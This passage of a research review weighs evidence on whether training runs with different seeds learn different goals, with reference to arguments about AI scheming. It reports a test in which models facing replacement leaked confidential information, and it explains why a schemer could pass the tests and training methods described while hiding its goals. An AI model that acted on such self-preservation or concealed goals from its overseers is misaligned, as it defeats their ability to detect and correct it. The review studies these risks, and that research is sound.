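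These models came from a collection that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, built by adding 45 new pretraining runs to five existing ones. The result was ten seeds at each of five sizes, all trained on the same 300-billion-token dataset. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, but the individual answers matched only moderately. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

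κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If the models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means two seeds give the same answer 62.5% of the time. So the slow reconvergence in token probabilities did not produce much more agreement on these tests.

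Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had spikes in their training loss. Both models had 410 million weights, the largest size in the collection, so greater size did not make every run reliable.

### Larger models

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), probably has the largest set of pretraining runs documented in detail that differ only in their seed. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, in the same order, and varied only the initial weights. On a test with roughly 10,000 questions about how a passage continues, the models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. On a programming test with only 164 problems, they averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

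Madaan and colleagues compared the models' scores but did not report whether the models got the same questions right. This matters because the smaller models in *PolyPythias* also had similar scores.

Scores sometimes vary more than this. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and substantial differences remained when only the initial weights changed. The same passage-completion test was one of the few stable measures. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The measured effect on grammar of first training on an artificial language ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the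 seed.

To find out how fast disagreement falls with size, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, pooled the predictions of several models of the same size. If the models agree exactly, pooling them gains nothing. If they make different errors, the pooled prediction has a lower loss than the models have on average, and the size of this gain measures how much they disagree. It followed a power law:

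disagreement ∝ *N*<sup>−γ</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the family of models. This is a slow decline. With γ at 0.20, a model has to be 32 times larger to halve the disagreement between runs. With γ at 0.08, it has to be almost 5,800 times larger.

As models got larger, the part of the loss that pooling could not remove fell faster than the part it could. Larger models make fewer errors overall, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that disagreement between runs accounts for a larger share of them. The size of this effect depends on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly.

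After an early period, disagreement between runs hardly changed as the training set grew. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could test this properly only on small models that they trained themselves to predict text character by character. Public models disagreed more on specialized material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text, but larger models disagreed less on this material too.

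In theory, very wide networks should agree across seeds, because a wider layer starts with a larger random sample of weights. With suitable weight scales and learning rates, the units in an infinitely wide layer would collectively behave the same way whatever the seed, much as two polls of a million people each give nearly the same result. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested how closely real networks approach this limit. On an easy image task, networks with 128 channels per layer behaved much like far wider ones throughout training, including in their outputs on individual images. A language task required a width of around 4,000, and narrower networks drifted further from the widest one as training went on.

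Vyas and colleagues found that the variance due to the initial weights fell in inverse proportion to width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so this would give a γ of about 0.5 if only the width changed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' much smaller values suggest that fully trained language models are still far from the limit. Wide networks' agreement also depended on seeing each example only once. When Vyas and colleagues repeated the data many times, even very wide networks still differed on the training set.

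Scale therefore seems to narrow the range of solutions slowly, at least for next-token predictions. The studies of larger models provide little evidence about unusual situations in which a schemer would act differently, and the slow decline is no reason to assume that differences there have already disappeared.

### A shared starting point

Sharing part of a training run has a much larger effect. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. They then checked for linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss doesn't rise along the straight line between the two sets of final weights.

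When Frankle and colleagues split the copies at the start, all but the smallest network had a barrier, and a mixture of the two sets of weights often did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared once one small classifier had completed 3% of its training before the split, while a larger one needed 20%. Copies split later had less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two networks, giving every copy the full number of training steps after the split, and got the same results.

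Training is most sensitive to small changes at the very start. Kwok and colleagues made two runs diverge by changing one initial weight, and found that small disturbances had much less effect when introduced 0.5% of the way through training. They also tried to match up the units of the diverged networks, in case both had learned the same thing with their units in a different order. The barriers remained, which suggests that the networks computed different functions. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in step size at the start both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity.

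A pretrained model is long past this stage when fine-tuning begins. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared image classifiers that started from the same pretrained weights with others that started from random weights. After training on a new task, the pretrained networks had no barrier between them, made similar mistakes and had similar representations. In one early layer, two pretrained networks trained on chest X-rays had a CKA similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for two that started from random weights. Networks that started from random weights had a barrier between them even when they shared the same starting weights.

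Neyshabur and colleagues propose that pretraining leads the network into a wide region of low loss, and that fine-tuning moves it only a short distance within that region. After training on one set of photographs, two fine-tuned networks were about 193 units apart in weight space, while two trained from random weights were 815 apart.

Networks in the same region can still give different answers to some questions, so the absence of a barrier does not mean perfect agreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement survives in language models that share the first part of a run. For their character-level models,

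share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (*b*/*T*)<sup>0.445</sup>

where *b* is the amount of training before the split and *T* is the total. Models that split after 0.5% of training lose about 8% of the disagreement that fully separate runs would have. Those that split halfway lose 63%, and those that split after 90% lose 82%. There is no single moment when the outcome becomes fixed, but shared history steadily reduces the differences.

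To save computing resources, developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter instead of changing all the weights. This reduces disagreement between runs even more. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained separate adapters on a late checkpoint, the resulting models disagreed two to four times less than models that split at the same checkpoint and continued ordinary training.

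### When fine-tuning still diverges

Fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model do not always end in the same region. The 100 fine-tuned BERTs all started from the same weights but formed two clusters, so Juneja and colleagues suggested that a pretrained language model may favor a small set of regions rather than one.

Kirk tried to explain when fine-tuning runs reach the same solution in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, which he wrote in about two hours. BERT had much less pretraining than RoBERTa or T5, another language model, and separate fine-tunings of BERT seemed to differ more. He suggests that a pretrained network contains many features that could help with a new task, and that different combinations of them work equally well on familiar examples. In his account, which combination a run ends up using depends on chance after shorter pretraining,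 but longer pretraining makes one combination clearly the most useful, so every run ends up using it.

Kirk concluded that fine-tuning the largest language models would probably be path-dependent. Developers typically make only one pass through the training data for these models, so he thought they stopped well before the models' training had converged, as BERT's had. He expected smaller models trained on more data to give more consistent results.

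Later evidence is mixed. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from three stages of pretraining and found that longer pretraining did not consistently make the results more stable. On two tasks, the fully pretrained model had the largest barriers. They suspected that it had become too specialized to its pretraining data. OLMo, a more recent language model, also sometimes became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on math problems. RoBERTa, one of Kirk's main examples, only partly fits his account, because the barriers between its fine-tuned versions were about as high as those between BERT's.

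Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results also count against Kirk's prediction, at least for refusals. Their base models had a single pretraining run of 100 billion tokens, yet two safety-trained copies of one base model failed on almost the same prompts. Copies with such similar refusals might still differ in other unfamiliar situations.

Whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more depends on what researchers measure. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study of BERT models in which changing the fine-tuning seed altered ordinary task predictions more than changing the pretraining seed did. But pretraining mattered more for the gender bias that Sellam and colleagues measured. When they averaged five fine-tuning runs for each pretrained BERT, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages of five runs picked at random, regardless of pretraining, would have had a standard deviation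 of only 0.05.

### Agreement through common ancestry

If a developer fine-tunes one base model ten times and all ten models behave the same way, they may agree only because they share the same pretraining, including its chance outcomes. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuning data determined their behavior.

Chang and colleagues call two models with the same base "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) twins. If identical twins attend the same school and both become shy, their shyness may have nothing to do with the school. Comparing unrelated pupils would test the school's influence better. The equivalent for language models is to give the same fine-tuning to base models from separate pretraining runs.

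That comparison changed the conclusion in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Two models' failures were clearly less correlated when the models shared only the data than when they shared a pretraining run. The best jailbreak template for one model was also the best for a model from the same pretraining run 67% of the time, but for a model from another pretraining run with the same data only 27% of the time. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from different public datasets, the gap in correlation between the two kinds of pair barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178.

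Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model could all share a hidden tendency to scheme. If half of all pretraining runs produced a base model that always became a schemer after fine-tuning, whatever the seed, and the other half produced one that never did, a developer who fine-tuned a single base model ten times would get either ten schemers or none. The ten results would be consistent, but a developer who relied on them would estimate that the complete training process produces schemers 100% or 0% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

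This is less of a problem for conclusions about models fine-tuned from that one base, because the ten runs are a sample of those models. But the counting argument is about what training as a whole tends to produce, and for that question ten fine-tunings of one base model are closer to one observation than to ten. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence against premise 1, that runs end in different solutions. It is also weak evidence against premise 2, because the fine-tuning data may have left the matter open and the base model may have decided it.

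### Earlier documents that settle what a model values

If an accident in pretraining can influence how a model responds to fine-tuning, developers might be able to do so deliberately. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellows program, did this by adding a stage, often called midtraining, between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its "spec", a description of how its developers want it to behave and why.

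Their simplest experiment resembles the thneeb example, with values instead of colors and shapes:

1. They wrote two specs. Both described a model that prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the reason was that the model values affordable things. In the other, it was that the model values American things.
2. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second.
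3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences.
4. They asked about subjects that the conversations had not covered, including art, transportation, fashion and politics.

The first copy consistently preferred cheaper items, and the second more often took pro-American positions. The fine-tuning data fit both values equally well, and the earlier documents determined which one the model generalized to. The effect was weaker in models trained on the documents but not on the cheese data, so the cheese data also contributed.

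Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In the test, a model acts as a company's email agent, comes across evidence that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, none of them resembling this situation. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-32B behaved harmfully in 68% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54%. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced these rates to 5% and 7%. Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about the spec, without midtraining, reduced them only to 48% and 14%.

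Midtraining's advantage may not last as fine-tuning grows. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero without midtraining, so this test could not show whether midtraining still helped. That part of the study used one training seed per setting, while the main results used four.

The content of the spec also mattered. When the spec listed rules without explaining them, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules lowered this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules lowered it to 12%. Several readings of an unexplained rule can fit the same examples, and an explanation seems to make the model more likely to adopt the intended one.

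OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found a much weaker effect with a different kind of document. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs behave well, and a second copy on documents in which AIs behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming and included no safety training.

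On multiple-choice questions similar to the fictional scenarios, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored highest and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies were about equally well aligned, and both did at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected scores on most of the conversation tests more than the choice of documents did.

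OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, so some of the odd differences between individual tests could be variation between runs. But the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues' documents explained the values behind later examples, and the fine-tuning then trained the model to act on those values. OpenAI's documents contained stories about other AIs, and the later training was mostly on solving technical problems, so there was no ambiguous lesson about values for the documents to clarify.

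Earlier training can also have effects that are hidden at first, as Lu and colleagues' six copies with matching refusal rates showed. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar delayed effect on a skill rather than a safety behavior. After specialized training on music, models that had seen some musical data during pretraining predicted music no better than models that had not. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music.

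The cheese experiment is direct evidence that fine-tuning data can leave a model's values undetermined, which supports premise 2 for that stage of training. As with Qin and colleagues' grammar rules, knowing which values fit the data was not enough to predict which ones a model would learn. Developers can use documents from earlier in training to favor the values they intend, if they can describe those values well enough. Ordinary pretraining text might have a similar, unplanned influence. The OpenAI study partly tested the worry that stories about dangerous AIs could make models behave like those AIs.

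Li and colleagues got similar results across four training seeds, but every run in the cheese experiment started from the same Llama base model. This shows that the documents can determine the outcome for that model. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on base models from separate pretraining runs to learn whether the same is true of other models.

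## From different behavior to different goals

The two Llama models that shared a taste in cheese gave different opinions on art and politics, and it is natural to say that one valued affordable things and the other American things. But premise 3, that the differences between runs extend to the models' goals, needs more than a description that fits some answers. A difference in behavior is good evidence of a difference in goals if it meets four conditions:

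- Both models stay competent in the situations where they differ. A model that flounders has no visible goal to compare.
- Each model's choices fit together, so that some of them predict the others.
- The pattern survives changes of setting that should not matter to a model with that goal.
- No simpler explanation predicts the choices equally well. Two models that fall for different jailbreaks, for example, may differ only in which disguises they see through.

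The clearest tests of these conditions come from small agents trained to play games with reinforcement learning, because researchers can rearrange a game and watch what the agent does.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, on unfamiliar inputs, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. One agent learned CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

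The agent was competent, but its goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The same agent's critic suggested a different goal. The critic estimated how much reward lay ahead, and training used that estimate to improve the actor, the part of the agent that chose the moves. The estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

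Langosco and colleagues also used a formal test of whether behavior is goal-directed at all, taken from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path, one in which an agent was trying to reach some goal *R* and one in which a "device" was following some fixed rule *d*.

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(path) = Σ *p*(path | *R*) × prior(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(path) = Σ *p*(path | *d*) × prior(*d*)

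If the first number is larger, the path looks goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues tried this on sample paths through a small grid. Paths toward the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For paths from a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. Sensible priors over goals are usually hard to choose, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complex environments, so the method would be impractical for a language model.

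The CoinRun agents misgeneralized in the same way across several seeds. This is a small example of different runs learning the same wrong goal, which Hubinger worries could happen if path dependence is low.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the tests. A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses this result against the counting argument. The commenter points out that the agents learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules other than coin-seeking would also fit that 2% of levels.

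The share of such levels needed depends on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, agents with standard training kept heading for the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough.

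Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that an agent with the wrong goal can do almost as well in training as the best possible agent. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.02 of the maximum. If the two goals differ in at most 2% of levels, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so it meets this threshold. They note that this shows only that misgeneralization is possible, because the proof leaves out inductive bias. The proof concerns the Rashomon set, meaning all the agents that do nearly as well as the best one, and the experiments show which part of that set training reaches.

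### A thousand maze agents

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for color over shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in that experiment. The agent received a shrunken image of the maze, and shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it was the only object in view.

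They built a simpler maze, five squares by five, in which both objects were visible and had pure colors. Training one agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their seed, which determined their initial weights and the mazes they trained on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes. They measured competence by the agent's average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Agents stepped on an unwanted object by accident about 20% of the time, so a rate of 80% counted as a full preference.

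The first 100 agents learned to find a yellow line, and then chose between a yellow gem and a line of another color:

| Color of the line | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Red | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green | Many preferred the line and others the gem, mostly without losing competence |
| Blue | Some lost much of their competence |

Seeds clearly affected behavior in the green test. But an agent whose goal was to reach lines should have chosen the red line as often as the green one, and an agent whose goal was to reach yellow things should have chosen the gem both times. Neither goal explains why so many agents changed their choice when the line's color changed.

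The explanation lies in how computers store images. An image has three channels, which record the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line in either of those channels. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Line | Line |
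| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

If an agent relies on the green channel, a green line looks just like the line from its training, and a red line is invisible to it. It should therefore choose the green line over the gem, but the gem over the red line. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite.

The textured backgrounds in the first mazes contained unequal amounts of the three colors, which probably explains why the red and green tests gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Those that favored the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for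 56% of the variation in the second (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.56).

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all. Another experiment was harder to explain. They expected agents trained to find a red line to generalize correctly, because a red line appears in only one channel. But when 100 such agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each.

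The "preference for shape" may not have been a goal. The agents that chose the green line over the yellow gem presumably did use shape, since the two objects are equally bright in the green channel. But if they had wanted lines, they would also have chosen a red line over the gem, and they tended not to. A simpler rule, "go to whatever looks most like the training line in the green channel", predicts both choices and accounts for much of the behavior. Two agents could have had the same goal, to reach the object from training, and made different choices because they looked for it in different channels.

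### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, which gave the agents more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and looked for unusual behavior.

Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly competent. The researchers call it Agent-439, after its seed. It might have relied on the blue channel, where a yellow line is invisible. But at least two other agents had a very strong preference for blue lines, and neither matched both Agent-439's preference for the white gem and its competence, so this may not be the full explanation. With far fewer seeds, the researchers would probably have missed Agent-439.

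Other outliers are weaker evidence of unusual goals. Agent-2875 did worse than a randomly moving agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, so it failed the competence condition in those tests. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. No ranking of the three colors fits these preferences, but they were so slight that they were almost certainly due to chance.

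### Whether choices fit together

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test of whether agents' choices are consistent with each other. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. Twelve of the agents trained on a single object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. Every agent then did 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colors or shapes the agent had never seen.

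Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. They assumed that the chance of choosing object *A* over object *B* depends only on the difference between the two scores:

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(score of *A* − score of *B*)</sup>)

If an agent chooses *A* over *B* 73% of the time, and *B* over *C* 73% of the time, then under this formula it should choose *A* over *C* 88% of the time. Erratic choices would not fit this pattern. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. These agents had seen only one object at a time during training, so training had not required their choices between objects to be consistent.

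However, an agent can rank objects consistently without having a goal. One that always went to whatever was brightest in the green channel would do so. The scores are good evidence that the agents were not behaving erratically, but they do not rule out the kind of explanation Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

The agents usually cared more about shape than color, although the yellow gem result had suggested the opposite. After training on a second object, they also still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If both objects were red, the second stage of training made an agent value red more, and the agent learned to value the second object's shape much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the objects could therefore change an agent's final preferences significantly.

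Brown and Young predicted many of an agent's preferences from its training history, using a model with only ten variables per agent, although each agent had 4.8 million weights. When they fitted this model only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the variation.

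This experiment varied the sequence of training, not the seed. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, although they suggest that the many similar combinations of objects partly make up for this. Their results show that a known difference in training can change what an agent pursues, but they don't show how much its preferences would change if its training were repeated with a new seed.

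### What a goal is

How much these experiments reveal about goals depends partly on what a goal is. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* contrasts two views. Goal realists think that a goal is something inside a system that explains its behavior. Some discussions of scheming assume an especially strong version of this view, in which a model has a "goal slot" whose contents could change while the rest of the model kept working, now toward the new goal. Goal reductionists, including Belrose and Pope, think that a model just learns many habits for different situations, and that people can call the overall pattern a goal if that helps describe it.

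This matters for the counting argument because of the philosopher Michael Huemer's principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely only at the most fundamental level of explanation. If goals are more fundamental than behavior, the principle could justify counting goals but not input-output functions, and the comparison with overfitting would no longer refute the counting argument. Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's principle, but they argue that goals would not meet it anyway.

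One of their reasons is that a separate goal slot would be inefficient, because a model would have to keep information that was useless for its current goal in case it ever got a different one. They also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. For example, a hospital program might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital into canceling surgery. The CoinRun agent showed a similar mismatch in practice when it ran past the wall to which its own critic assigned the highest value.

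Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. If most of the dots around it are flies, natural selection cannot favor one aim over the other. They answer that there is no precise inner aim to discover. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

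But a model may eventually encounter a situation that was unlikely during training, and the main worry about schemers is how they would behave then. The reductionist view is compatible with this worry, because it rules out a difference in goals only between models that would behave alike in every possible scenario. A schemer and a sincerely helpful model would act differently if they had a real chance to take control.

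For a reductionist, a seed study that covers enough situations can measure differences in goals directly, because broad and consistent differences in choices are differences in goals. For a realist, behavior is only evidence of goals. Two models with the same goal might act differently because they perceive different things, and two models with different goals might have the same reasons to behave well. A realist would therefore also want evidence from inside the networks, for example that changing one component redirects all of an agent's skills toward a new object.

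The two views agree that "wants lines" describes the maze agents poorly, both as a summary of their behavior and as an account of what caused it.

### Systematic errors and inconsistent ones

A model can also misbehave without consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of this there is by dividing models' errors into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

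Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers to the same question differ. If a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias, but if it picks a different option each time, much of its error is variance.

They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from some of the most advanced models of mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They give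 the example of an AI that gets distracted by French poetry while running a nuclear power plant.

This is not the variance that seed studies measure. Hägele and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and varied only its sampled answers and, in some tests, the examples in its prompt. To study seeds as well, researchers would need several answers from each of several runs. They could then divide the total variance into two parts:

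total variance = variance between the runs' averages + average variance within a run

Suppose ten runs each get many chances to do something harmful, and overall they take half of them. If we count harmful actions as 1 and harmless ones as 0, the total variance is 0.25, however the harmful actions are distributed among the runs. If five runs always do the harmful thing and the other five never do, all of this variance is between runs, and the models may well have different goals. If every run does it half the time, all of the variance is within runs, and there is no sign that the models' goals differ.

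Critics argue that the study provides little evidence about how coherent a model's goals are. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that the main measure is a ratio, so a model that rarely makes errors could score as highly incoherent if those errors were random, while a broken program that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. Replying under the post, someone speaking for the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results may have an explanation unrelated to the particular models.

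Another objection in the first critique is that the study basically assumes away deceptive schemers. The method measures error on tasks with a known right answer, and a schemer that answered every test question correctly would have no error to divide into bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that needing known answers limits what the method can measure about hidden objectives.

### Different goals behind the same behavior

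The maze agents behaved differently for reasons that may have had little to do with their goals. Schemers pose the reverse problem, because they may behave alike even when their goals differ. A schemer that wants to fill the world with paper clips and one that wants to prove theorems have the same reason to give their developers helpful answers.

A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that the CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of scheming, and doubts that the CoinRun example is a good way to think about today's most advanced language models.

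If a model were capable of scheming, moving the coin might not help. Placing coins randomly changed the CoinRun agents' behavior because an agent that ran past a coin lost reward. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so it would lose no reward. A method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested has a similar limitation. It searches for the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and trains on those more often. This kept agents heading for the cheese when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the original levels, but a schemer would not fall short on any training level. In theory, an ideal version of the method guarantees nearly optimal behavior on every level that training can include, but a schemer could meet that guarantee and wait to act on its own goals until it was in a situation outside training.

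The four conditions would not expose schemers either. In ordinary tests, a schemer would behave competently, consistently and stably across settings, and sincere helpfulness would seem the simplest explanation. The conditions help researchers avoid inferring differences in goals where there are none, but they are much less useful for finding differences that models have a reason to hide.

Even a test that convinced models they could safely seize power might not reveal each model's goal. The paper-clip schemer and the theorem schemer would probably both start by avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, since these steps help with almost any goal. Such a test could still show which runs had produced schemers, and that would be enough for premise 5, which concerns how often training produces a schemer.

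## Why a few seeds cannot rule out rare solutions

Suppose researchers had a test that detected every schemer, used it on five models trained with different seeds, and found none. That would be good news, but premise 5 is about the share of all training runs that end in a schemer, and five runs without one are compatible with a wide range of shares.

### The upper limit after a clean result

Doctors face the same problem when a few patients try a new treatment and none of them has a bad reaction. If a fraction *p* of runs produce schemers, one run avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, calculate the highest rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

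(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This value is the 95% upper limit. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of operations. They advise using it only for more than 30 cases, and the table shows why:

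| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 512 | 0.58% | 0.59% |

Researchers can also use the formula to work out how many runs a study needs. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 clean runs. Getting it below 0.1%, Belrose and Pope's rough ceiling for the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously, takes 2,995. Chang and colleagues cite 15,000 GPU hours for pretraining a model with 7 billion weights, so 299 such runs would take about 4.5 million GPU hours.

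To get a best guess rather than an upper limit, we have to combine the clean runs with a prior, a judgment of how likely each rate was before the experiment. If we treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after five clean runs is 1/7, or about 14%. Another standard prior, also meant to be neutral, gives 1/12, or about 8%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about such conflicts and recommend a prior that includes whatever is already known. They also argue that using the upper limit to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a developer might reject the safer of two training methods only because it had fewer clean runs and so a higher limit. But for scheming, the two sides of the counting debate disagree about the prior itself.

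### Tests that miss schemers

When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The limits above account only for the number of cases, because they assume a perfect test.

Veterinarians have a standard way to allow for an imperfect test, since countries often have to show that their cattle are free of a disease before they can sell them abroad. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". If a test recognizes an infected animal with probability *d*, a randomly chosen animal tests positive with probability *pd*, assuming no false alarms. The same reasoning applies to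 training runs, and the upper limit becomes

*p* = (1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>) / *d*

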